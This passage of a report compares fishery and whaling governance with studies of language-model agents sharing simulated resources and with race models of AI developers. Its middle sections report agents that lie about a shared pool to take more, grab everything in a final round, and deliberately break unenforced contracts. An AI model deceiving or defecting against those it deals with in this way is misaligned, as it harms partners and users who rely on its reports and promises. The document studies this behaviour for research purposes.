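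The Soviet delegation kept finding reasons to delay. It declined to discuss observers while Norway and the Netherlands were temporarily outside the convention. It then wanted all observers on Soviet ships to come from communist countries, and later demanded a new division of the catch. Japan, which had its own reasons to avoid inspection, often helped it delay.

The scheme finally began in 1972. In the last season before it, three Soviet fleets took the equivalent of 2,134 blue whales, not counting sperm whales, against a quota of less than 1,000. (The commission counted two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales as one blue whale.)

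Large-scale illegal catches then stopped, but some cheating continued. The Soviet Union and Japan exchanged observers while Japan was buying Soviet whale meat, and some Japanese observers knowingly went along with illegal catches. Crews deceived other observers. According to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*, a catcher boat with a forbidden whale would radio ahead so that the factory ship's crew could distract the observer for the half hour it took to cut up the whale. Soviet whalers illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the scheme's first year.

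In the 1964–65 season they had killed 1,018 in the Antarctic. Observers probably account for only part of the difference, since far fewer whales were left by 1972 and the commission was also introducing separate limits for each species. But the secret report of 1961 suggests that the Soviet industry expected observers to have a large effect.

Even perfect observers could only have enforced the existing limits, which for years were higher than the commission's scientists recommended. The Netherlands disputed every sign of decline. It also delayed the division of the catch, at one point over the equivalent of ten blue whales. It eventually received a share of 900 units and caught 457 in the following season. During these negotiations, several countries left the convention and the members set their own voluntary limits, which together allowed more whaling than before. None of this involved secret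 catches, and it resembles the present dispute over mackerel.

### Mackerel moves north-west

Six "coastal states" share the mackerel of the north-east Atlantic: the European Union (which negotiates as a single party), the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland. Russia also catches this mackerel, mainly in international waters. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises all of them on how much they can safely catch. Its report *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025) gives catches by country and area.

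Iceland's mackerel catch rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 112,286 in 2008. The Faroese catch rose from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011. The northern waters between the Norwegian Sea and Greenland supplied about 10% of the total catch in 2006 and 49% in 2014. Catches also depend on where boats have permission to fish, but mackerel had clearly become plentiful in waters where few boats had caught them before.

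Since 2010 the parties have had no common agreement on quotas, so the quotas in the table are the sum of what each party declared. They include unused quota carried over from the year before. Where ICES gave a range, the table uses the upper end. All amounts are in thousands of tonnes.

| Year | Scientific advice | Declared quotas | Catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 572 | 885 | 877 | 53% |
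| 2011 | 672 | 959 | 950 | 41% |
| 2012 | 639 | 927 | 900 | 41% |
| 2013 | 542 | 906 | 937 | 73% |
| 2014 | 1,011 | 1,392 | 1,402 | 39% |
| 2015 | 906 | 1,229 | 1,216 | 34% |
| 2016 | 774 | 1,057 | 1,100 | 42% |
| 2017 | 857 | 1,173 | 1,161 | 35% |
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 | 86% |
| 2019 | 770 | 864 | 838 | 9% |
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 1,032 | 12% |
| 2021 | 852 | 1,199 | 1,083 | 27% |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 | 32% |
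| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 1,057 | 35% |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 | 21% |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (estimate) | 31% |
| 2026 | 174 | – | about 400 (forecast) | about 130% |

From 2010 to 2024 the fleets caught about 97% of what their governments allowed. Governments had therefore authorized nearly all the overfishing, unless crews left a lot of their catch unreported.

### The deals of 2025 and 2026

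By 2025 the mackerel stock had fallen below the level at which ICES expects it to breed well. ICES advised a catch limit of 174,357 tonnes for 2026, a cut of 70%, which would give the stock a 50% chance of being above that level in 2027. The risk of the stock still being below that level would be 79% if the fleets caught as much as in 2025, and 39% if they stopped fishing.

The EU wanted to follow the advice. According to WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North East Atlantic*, most members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which regulates fishing in international waters, rejected the EU's proposal. In December 2025 the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroes instead agreed on 299,010 tonnes, one of the alternatives ICES had calculated. Compared with the advice, this raised the risk from 50% to 57% and let the fleets catch about 125,000 tonnes more. That must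 have appealed to ministers facing angry fishers.

Their *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025), which the UK government published, gives the four parties a combined 79.45% of the total. It runs through 2028 and continues after that, but a party can then leave on 12 months' notice. A party that exceeds its quota by up to 10% loses the same amount from its quota the next year, and the document provides no further penalty. The four also asked ICES to simulate what would happen if catches were always 10%, 20% or 30% above the advice, so they evidently considered this realistic.

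The deal left 20.55% of the 299,010-tonne total for the EU, Greenland and Russia, which were not part of it. World Fishing quotes a Scottish minister's estimate that the deal would hold the six coastal states' quotas to about 107.5% of the total, compared with almost 118% without it. Russia set its own quota at 67,548 tonnes, or 22.5% of the total. Together, these quotas come to about 130% of the total, or 389,000 tonnes. Norway's Institute of Marine Research put the expected catch for 2026 at around 400,000 tonnes in *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026). That is more than twice the scientific advice but only about half the previous year's catch.

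In September 2026 ICES estimated that the stock was just above the critical level and doubled its recommended catch for 2027 to 352,938 tonnes. In *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026), a representative of the Scottish industry said that this vindicated the higher limit for 2026. That seems generous, since the Norwegian institute's mackerel scientist credited both the reduced catch and a fair number of two-year-old fish joining the breeding stock. Even if the fleets follow the new advice, there is a 33% risk that the stock will be below the critical level again in 2028.

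Fishnews' *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту* reports that the six coastal states accepted the new total in October 2026 but again failed to agree on shares.

### Defection or a failure to agree?

A member defects by breaking a rule of the agreement, and the scientific advice is not one. The events of 2024 come closer to defection. That October, according to the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks* (2024), all six coastal states agreed on a total catch of 576,958 tonnes for 2025. The declared quotas then added up to 760,714 tonnes. The excess was more than twice what Russia had caught in 2024, so the six states' quotas almost certainly exceeded the agreed total even without Russia's.

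It is as if the ten crews on the lake had agreed to take 100 tonnes in total and each had then claimed 13. Together they would have broken the agreement, but none of them could say which crews had claimed too much. It is more accurate to call this a failure to agree on shares than to call it defection, though each government could see that the quotas added up to too much.

Shares are hard to settle partly because a country's recent catches may strengthen its claim. In Baird Maritime's *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing*, the EU fishing industry complained that the December deal rewarded countries for years of inflated quotas. Iceland took less than 1% of the catch in 2006 and now has a basic share of 12.5%, while the Faroese share rose from 2.5% to 13.35%. These shares might also reflect where the fish now live. But if governments expect the next deal to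 follow recent catches, those that limit their catches give up fish now and may get a smaller share later.

In June 2026 the other NEAFC members limited Russia's mackerel catch in international waters to 1,495 tonnes, and Russia objected. They also barred their own vessels from refuelling Russian boats that exceeded the limit or taking fish from them at sea. The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026) reports that that summer the EU turned away ships carrying mackerel above the limit. These are the kind of trade restrictions Barrett had in mind, and it is too early to tell whether they will work. In November NEAFC set a similar limit of 1,765 tonnes for 2027, and Russia voted against it (*НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*, Fishnews, citing Russia's fisheries research institute).

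Countries that impose sanctions may also need something from the country they are punishing. In December 2026, Local.fo's *Faroese Barents Sea catch quotas to rise in 2027* reported that the Faroes had raised Russia's mackerel quota under their bilateral deal to 4,959 tonnes. In return, Faroese boats can catch cod and haddock in Russian waters.

The whaling commission had rules that applied to each member, and the Soviet Union hid its breaches of them, so observers could help by counting the catch on deck. Mackerel scientists once had a similar problem, and ICES still gives little weight to catch figures from before 2000 because it suspects considerable under-reporting. The figures since then are good enough to show overfishing year after year, and governments announce their excessive quotas openly. From 2027 the UK will require electronic monitoring on boats that fish for mackerel and similar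 species in its waters. This will help inspectors catch skippers who exceed their quotas, but governments will still disagree about which of them should accept smaller quotas.

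## Simulated commons with AI agents

In some recent experiments, language models play all the fishers on a lake. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text that answers in ordinary words, and researchers call one in this role an agent. Each round, the agent receives a description of the lake and chooses how much to catch, and the simulation then calculates how many fish are left. Researchers can repeat a run many times with one rule changed and read the reasons an agent writes down before it acts.

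### Five agents and a lake

The best-known simulation is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five copies of the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately. The simulation then reveals each agent's catch, and the agents discuss it freely. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the 100-tonne limit, so the agents can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, fishing ends permanently. The survival rate is the share of runs in which the resource lasts 12 months. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to grass on a pasture and clean water in a river.

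Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never sustained the resource for the full year, and most of those used it up in the first month or soon after. GPT-4o had the highest survival rate, at 53.3%. These models are now long out of date.

Newer models do better, though not reliably. In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025), cooperative agents kept a GovSim resource going for all 12 rounds without overusing it. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models in a harsher version, where an agent starves and drops out if it can't find seven units of fish a round from its catch or savings. With plenty of fish in the lake, no agent starved during the 12 rounds in 52.5% of runs.

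*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports much higher survival. Four agents share a pool of $120, and each may take up to $30 a round. Whatever remains then doubles, up to a maximum of $120. Five of the six models in the main comparison preserved the pool in every run. One of the five, GPT-4o, had a survival rate of only 53.3% in GovSim, so Borah's game must be easier. An agent gains little by taking more than its share, because it earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves in the pool. If everyone takes $15, each earns 20 a round, and an agent that takes $30 while the others still take $15 earns 21.25.

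### Did the agents see it coming?

An agent that overfishes may not foresee that the fish will run out, or it may foresee this and take more anyway. Only the second can be defection, and only if the agents had agreed on a limit. GovSim's measure of overuse doesn't separate the two, because it compares catches with what the lake can sustain, not with what the agents promised.

Further tests by Piatti and colleagues suggest that the agents overfished because they failed to foresee the effect on the stock. Models that were better at calculating a sustainable catch also kept the resource going for longer. When a model had to choose a catch without a group to talk to, it picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. When the researchers gave the agents a sentence stating how much everyone could take without shrinking the stock, average survival rose by four months. An agent that was knowingly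 overfishing would have learned little from this. But the sentence may also have worked as a moral appeal or given the agents a number to agree on.

A third possibility is that the agents fail to coordinate. GovSim agents overused the resource by 22% more without the monthly discussion. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) also removed communication, and then changed only the agents' reasoning steps. Agents that tried to predict one another's choices caught 207 units in total, while agents that worked out a division of the fish from the situation they could all see, and then took their own share, caught 400. The latter did not need to be more honest or better at forecasting the stock to catch more. Copies of one model have trouble predicting one another because each is trying to guess the choice of a copy that is making the same guess about it.

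*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with a calculated plan to judge whether overuse was avoidable. Four agents share an energy reserve that refills fastest when it is half full. Each agent needs 10 kilowatt-hours a night and is 2.75 short, so together they need 11 from the reserve. In the scarcest condition, the reserve can replace at most 9.17 a night, so each agent would have to give up roughly half a kilowatt-hour a night to stay within that limit. The agents can't communicate and are instructed to keep their own electricity going for the whole run.

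When the reserve could replenish as much as the agents needed, they preserved it. In the scarcest condition, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, although the calculated plan would have sustained it under the same rules. This harmed the agents themselves, since they had to buy over 90% of their grid energy in the second half of the run.

The researchers also calculated what four purely selfish users would do. With a discount factor of 0.95, these users would preserve the reserve. With a discount factor of 0.90, they would be less patient and drain it to an average of 58% below the level at which it refills fastest. The three models had average shortfalls between 39% and 58%, so the agents behaved like the less patient users. More reasoning reduced Gemini's shortfall from 46% to 10% but did not help GPT or Grok.

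Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that limited planning, a partial understanding of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate could each produce this pattern. Their design shows that the agents could have avoided the collapse, but it can't test for defection because they had no agreement to break.

### Kings who take everything

Borah also tested what happens when one of the four agents has more power. A "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but can take no more than $30. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that is left. In a final version, the king alone sees the size of the pool and announces it to the others, truthfully or not. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds, out of five runs for each model and game.

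| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Poor foresight is a weaker explanation here. In separate test questions, all six models nearly always preferred a sustainable plan to taking as much as possible right away. GPT-4o-mini also chose a sustainable amount on every question in another test, but the pool collapsed almost immediately when it played the king. A model that can work something out in a test may still fail to use it in the game.

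GPT-4o's written reasoning is more direct evidence. As king, it took about $15 a round and wrote that this kept the pool healthy. In the last round it took about $75 and wrote that the pool's future no longer mattered. This is the reasoning Faysse describes for a known final season, and it depends on foresight.

Kings who could lie did so in 108 of 115 rounds. They could see the true figure, so the false reports were not miscalculations. Most understated the pool, which encouraged the others to take less and left more for the king.

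None of this is defection, however, because the agents had made no agreement and the rules allowed the king to take everything and announce any number. The experiment can show whether an agent knowingly profits at the others' expense, but not whether it would break a promise.

### Selfish instructions and large groups

Some researchers deliberately add selfish agents to the simulation. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer with instructions to care only about its own profit, GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, agents with uncooperative strategies caused a collapse within one to seven rounds. These experiments measure how much damage a cheating agent can do, but not how often an agent would cheat without being told to.

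In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of up to 256 agents. They instructed three models to serve either the group or themselves, and asked them to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into computer code. In the commons game, an agent takes either its full equal share of the stock or half of it. The stock grows back if everyone takes half, but nothing is left after one round if everyone takes a full share.

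The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever was earning more. In groups of four, 56% of users ended up with group-minded agents, and total earnings were 91% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of 64, only 19% of users did, and earnings were 15% of the way. By chance, a small group sometimes consisted entirely of group-minded agents, which could then do well enough for others to copy them. This hardly ever happens in a group of 64.

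Selfish agents in this study take more because they are instructed to look after themselves. But when 64 of Gemini's group-minded strategies played only with one another, they got just halfway to the best result because of poor planning or coordination, not selfishness. The agents were anonymous and could not talk, so again they had no agreement to break.

### Laws that agents write and contracts they break

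In Rehm's simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, agents can make binding rules. After each round of fishing, they hold a discussion and write proposed laws as short computer programs. The simulation tests each proposal and usually shows the agents what the law would do. If a majority votes for it, the law takes effect and runs again in every later round. Laws can limit catches, impose penalties, redistribute savings or expel a member.

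When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the share of runs without starvation from 52.5% to 75%. The study made six such comparisons, and after correcting for this, a difference this large could easily be due to chance. In another version, the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents, and almost every run ended badly with or without self-government. Across these two versions, the agents often proposed expelling someone but passed only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named the agent to be expelled.

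Rehm then ran controlled votes on versions of one expulsion law. The law passed 8% of the time when it took effect immediately and the preview named the victim, and 55% of the time when the expulsion was delayed and the preview named nobody. Two-thirds of the voters who saw a summary of the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their written reasons, so most of them had understood what the law would do.

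The simulation carries out these laws automatically, so it provides little evidence about whether agents would keep a rule they could break. The same is true of the student experiments in which a computer enforced the limit.

That requires an agreement that an agent can choose to keep or break. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) provides one, although it is a contract between a customer and a supplier, not a commons. Payments and deliveries alternate over 11 weeks, and nobody enforces the contract. The study tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are more recent than the models in the commons studies.

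The agents broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role, when their partner kept it as long as they did. GPT-5.6 Sol was the worst customer, typically withholding the last payment once all the goods had arrived. The agents broke easy contracts about as often as difficult ones. A preliminary analysis of their written reasoning, assisted by a language model, classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches and 55.6% of the suppliers' as deliberate. Suppliers have more opportunity to make honest mistakes because they have to buy ingredients at uncertain prices.

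This is much clearer evidence of defection than any commons simulation provides. But the agents were told to earn as much as possible and had no reason to expect further dealings. When Sajja and colleagues told them not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

### What this says about people and companies

Language models are trained on texts that include Hardin, Ostrom and many textbook examples of fisheries. An agent that proposes a catch of 10 tonnes each may be repeating what fishers do in such texts. Newer models may also have been trained on descriptions of GovSim, which would inflate their survival rates.

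Borah tested part of this objection by replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral names, which made almost no difference to the two models he tried. The agents were therefore probably not imitating stories about greedy kings. But a shared pool that doubles every round is still easy to recognise as a commons problem.

The objection that agents are sensitive to prompts is harder to answer. In Rehm's controlled votes, when the lake could not feed everyone, agents accepted their own expulsion 91% of the time after reading a sentence about duty to the community and 2.5% of the time after reading one about self-interest. Wording affects people too, but one sentence would probably not change the votes of a village of fishers that much. A defection rate from a simulation is therefore a poor estimate of how often people would cheat.

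Even a close match with human behaviour can be misleading if the incentives differed. In the first round of Borah's game, GPT-4o took $17.40, close to the average of $18.16 that 19 human kings took in an earlier laboratory experiment. But the human kings played only once, while GPT-4o was playing the first of 12 announced rounds, which gave it a reason to take less.

These simulations resemble companies even less. The Soviet whaling fleets broke the rules largely because of bonuses and targets inside the industry, whereas an agent with a one-sentence goal has no managers, staff or investors who want different things. Simulations could still help people drafting an agreement to find loopholes. In Borah's game, limiting the most powerful agent to $30 raised average survival from 4.5 rounds to 8.2. This is a reason to test such a limit with people, but not to assume it would work.

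### When agents really share a resource

These objections matter much less if the question is how AI agents themselves will behave. Deployed agents also run on prompts and have learned from the same texts, and some already share a limited resource. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an organisation whose agents share a daily pool of credits for an online service. No agent has a reason to save credits for the others. Unlike overfishing, however, overuse does not reduce the later supply, because the pool refills every day regardless of how much the agents used.

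Some of the trouble so far looks more like failed foresight than defection. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) relays an anecdote about a student who accidentally used up a whole course's AI budget. *HiveMind* (2026) describes agents that share access to a model and, when it is overloaded, make the overload worse by repeatedly retrying. Its solution is a single program that decides when each agent may retry. Willis and colleagues mention that programs collecting training data sent small code-hosting websites so many requests that some went down.

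The remedy depends on why an agent overuses the resource. An agent that can't foresee a shortage may need only better information or a scheduler, but an agent that knowingly exceeds its share needs a limit it can't get around. Such limits should be easier to enforce on a computing service than in a fishery, because the service's owner can count every request. It is harder to know how today's agents would behave without limits, because most of the commons studies used small, cheap models and none tested the strongest ones available in December 2026.

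## Does the commons comparison fit AI developers?

Frontier developers are the handful of companies that build AI models at or near the most capable level. Some of them have made safety agreements, which are shared commitments to limit or check what they build, train or release. Their position looks like that of the crews on the lake, since each company profits from its own speed while everyone shares the danger of an accident. However, the crews all draw on the same stock of fish, and it is less obvious what resource the developers share.

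### What would the developers be using up?

The closest match to a fish stock is probably a limit on how much risk society will tolerate. Suppose people would accept a 10% chance of catastrophe in total, and each reckless release carries a 1% chance. Ten releases would use up almost all of that tolerance, so each company's release leaves less for the others. However, this resource exists only if someone sets the limit and enforces it. A lake can run out of fish even if the crews never agreed on a quota, but without an enforced limit, companies can make an eleventh reckless release as easily as the tenth.

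Whether the comparison fits also depends on how the risks from different companies combine. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds up the dangers from every company's research. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume instead that the danger depends only on the most capable model anywhere. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, a second company that catches up with the leader adds no danger, so it doesn't deplete a shared resource as another user of a commons would.

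Public trust is another candidate for the shared resource, because an accident at one company may turn people against all of them. But when one company benefits from trust, it doesn't leave less for the others, so trust is more like a public good that careless companies can damage. When users can tell the companies apart, trust is hardly shared at all. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users deal with a developer repeatedly and can check its work. Users who have come to trust the developer become wary again if a check reveals a breach, so each developer has its own reputation to lose.

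The developers might also share the time left for safety work before models become too dangerous to control. All of them can use the same month for safety research without using it up, but a single company that races ahead shortens the time for everyone. On the lake, nine crews can make up for a tenth that takes too much by catching less themselves, whereas nine careful developers can do little to delay a reckless one.

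In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) class ocean fish stocks as a common-pool resource but consider classing AI safety as a global public good, like a stable climate. When one company uses a published safety technique, the others can still use it just as much. Blomquist and colleagues expect companies to invest too little in safety because each pays the full cost of its own work while everyone shares the benefits.

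This makes the public goods experiments at least as relevant to AI as the token game. Many commons agreements also require contributions, which narrows the difference. Members of the Philippine zanjeras, for example, must work on the dam as well as limit the water they take. A larger difference is that AI developers are racing for a prize, and most formal models of their situation start from that race.

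### Early models of races and pledges

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and every team gets 0. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is the enmity between them.

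The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for μ = 2 and e = 1. An e of 1 means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. But this may not hold when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. Knowing more about other teams also increases the risk here, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

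The teams in this model choose only once and cannot respond to what a rival did, so information cannot deter anyone. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the evidence that monitoring protects commons. The teams also have no agreement to break, which is the model's main weakness for this report.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) does include agreements. Two developers race over many rounds for a large prize, and in each round they either take precautions, which is slow and costly, or skip them. A developer that skips them in every round and wins has some probability of losing everything. If skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, the outcome without an agreement depends on that probability. Above 78%, the developers learn to take precautions. Below 33%, they earn more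 by skipping them, even as a group. Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if both took precautions, but they learn to skip them.

The developers can pledge to each other to be careful, but some cheat after pledging. Either an outside institution or a developer that kept its pledge can punish a cheat by slowing it down, though a developer that does this also slows itself. Developers copy those that earn more. In the lower part of the middle range, developers that pledge and punish cheats become the most common type. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive. Developers that openly refuse to pledge face no punishment, so the scheme doesn't stop them from taking risks when the danger is low.

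The main weakness is that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. Its rival loses nothing, and the calculation leaves out the public. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares people with language models in a similar racing game, also keeps the risk private. In its game, an unsafe round moves a company 1.5 steps forward instead of one, and only a winner can suffer a setback.

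*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) models when people will adopt ethical guidelines for AI. Each member of a group can follow a guideline by giving up a share c of what they own. If enough members do, the group is safe. If too few do, then with probability r everyone in the group loses a share m. Following the guideline is therefore in a member's own interest only if the chance that it brings the group up to the number needed for safety is greater than c/(rm).

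Suppose c is 10%, rm is 50%, half the group must follow the guideline, and each other member does so with probability one half. A member then gains by following the guideline only if the chance that its choice tips the group exceeds 20%. That chance is 37.5% in a group of four and 17.6% in a group of 20, so only members of the smaller group gain.

This is mildly encouraging, because there are few frontier developers and each could determine whether cooperation succeeds. But LaCroix and Mohseni assume that anyone who says they will cooperate does so, so their model can help explain who signs an agreement but not who breaks one. In their model, a failure also harms only the group in which it happens, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm people outside the group too.

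### Adding a shared disaster

In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one of three companies wipes out what all three stand to gain. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. It takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed adds, because the other two bear the rest, but it keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner, along with better odds of winning the market.

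Hazard here means the rate at which catastrophe strikes, and it adds up over time. With N companies, a racing company will accept one more month of delay only if that lowers the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the result is about 8.3%. If a single rule bound all three companies, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25%.

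If the companies race, they get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the best common rule for the companies, it takes 69 months and the chance is 6%. If only one company adopts the rule's limit, its rivals cut research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. One company's restraint therefore achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would.

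Gan also calculates how much of the danger comes from the contest for the prize and how much from companies ignoring the harm to others, which is the part that resembles a commons. The shares depend on which cause one removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference between racing and the common rule if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if it is 25%. So in this model, the theory of the commons applies to between about a third and a little over half of the problem.

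These shares depend on the assumptions behind them. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The common rule allows only 0.06% of computing power for such research, which is close to a complete halt. If the rule could delay the companies by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

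Fudenberg and Koh let two companies change their development speed at any time and respond to each other, as the fishing crews could. Safety work advances at a fixed fraction g of the companies' top speed, and disaster becomes possible once the leading model gets ahead of safety work. At top speed, a company's own development raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's development reduces that profit at the smaller rate β. In the simplest case, the yearly hazard of disaster is a constant λ whenever the leading model is ahead of safety work.

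If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain a safe pace. If λ is above (1 − g)α, a safe pace is stable and constant racing is not. Between these limits, either can last, and the threat of a race can keep both companies at the safe pace. With α = 0.6, β = 0.4 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.1 and 0.3, which correspond to yearly chances of disaster of about 10% and 26%.

The model also covers companies that can hide their progress until they release a system. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 25% a year, suppose the yearly chance of disaster is 11%. The threat of a race then keeps both companies to the agreement only if neither can hide its progress for more than about six and a half months. At 18%, the limit rises to a little over three and a half years, because a company that cheats has more to fear from the disaster itself. However, the model treats hidden systems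 as harmless until release. If a system could cause a catastrophe while still inside the company, secrecy would be more dangerous than these figures suggest.

### Members, prizes and hidden breaches

Developers have some advantages over fishers. They are few and everyone knows who they are, partly because only a handful of firms and states can obtain the computing power needed. As in Barrett's treaty model, a small group has more reason to cooperate, though each additional member matters. In Gan's model, companies use 11% of their computing power for capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the maximum possible, when there are four.

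The prize of winning the market makes an agreement harder to keep. A developer that breaks a limit may gain a lasting lead, whereas a crew that overfishes this year is no better placed to overfish next year. In Gan's model, a company a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the market, compared with 33% if all three are level. If the rivals then abandon the agreement, they start from behind, so their threat to abandon it is a weaker deterrent than it would be on the lake.

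A bigger market raises the temptation much as a higher price for fish does. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, firms in a large enough market race even though they can expect success to leave them worse off. They also find that when the same resources are split among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed.

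Sharing the prize would reduce the temptation. When Gan halves the prize's share of what the companies stand to gain, research falls from 50% to 8% of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. Han and colleagues discuss a proposal of this kind, the Windfall Clause, under which developers would promise in advance to share very large profits with society.

If a breach causes an irreversible catastrophe, there will be no later rounds in which to punish it. The farmers of Valencia could start with small fines because the canal survived a stolen turn of water. Graduated sanctions might suit a late safety report or a skipped test, but they make little sense for a release that could end in disaster, because the agreement has to prevent the first breach. A company that expects to win soon and stay ahead also has little to fear from retaliation, like Faysse's fishers in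 their last season. But a catastrophe would hit the company that caused it as well, which gives it a reason for restraint that a single overfishing crew barely has.

Breaches are also easier to hide among AI developers. A farmer in Valencia could see his neighbour's open gate, but AI companies usually see a rival's model only after its release. In this respect the developers are closer to the Soviet whaling fleets, whose large illegal catches stopped only after foreign observers came aboard. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could play a similar role. Armstrong and colleagues' result suggests that publishing everyone's progress could intensify the race if the companies have no agreement to enforce.

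### The law, foreign rivals and the rule-makers

Competition law could obstruct safety agreements among AI developers, a problem that village fishers seldom face. Much of the theory of repeated agreements comes from research on cartels, which competition law exists to break up. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) considers a pact under which American developers would all pause when a model shows dangerous capabilities. A court could treat the pact as an agreement to restrict output, which the Sherman Act was meant to prevent. Another American statute treats some research ventures more leniently, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. In December 2024, the American antitrust authorities also withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

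Felstead thinks many safety collaborations would survive a legal challenge, but that legal uncertainty alone may discourage companies from trying. He proposes that Congress allow output limits tied to specific dangers, for a limited time and subject to review. The divers of Puerto Peñasco only lacked official backing, but an agreement among AI developers might itself be illegal, in which case its members could hardly ask a court to enforce it.

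Foreign developers are the obvious outsiders. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, notes that opponents of a slowdown often point to the competition between the United States and China. Members of a domestic pact cannot exclude a foreign rival, which could both take the prize and cause the catastrophe. Developers might abandon their own limits in response to a foreign lead, or even a rumour of one, as the divers of Puerto Peñasco did in response to the newcomers.

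Developers can write their own rules, which should help if they resemble the students and forest users who complied more readily with rules they had made. But most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm have no vote on those rules, unlike the members of an irrigation association, who suffer from their own bad rules. Even Gan's common rule is best only for the companies, because it leaves out everyone else's losses. Developers could therefore agree on a limit that is too loose, as the whaling commission did when it set quotas above what its scientists recommended, and still comply with it fully.

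AI developers could also write rules that keep smaller competitors out. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established firms, and private rules could do the same. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such a rule from a sincere precaution.

### Ostrom's principles applied to AI

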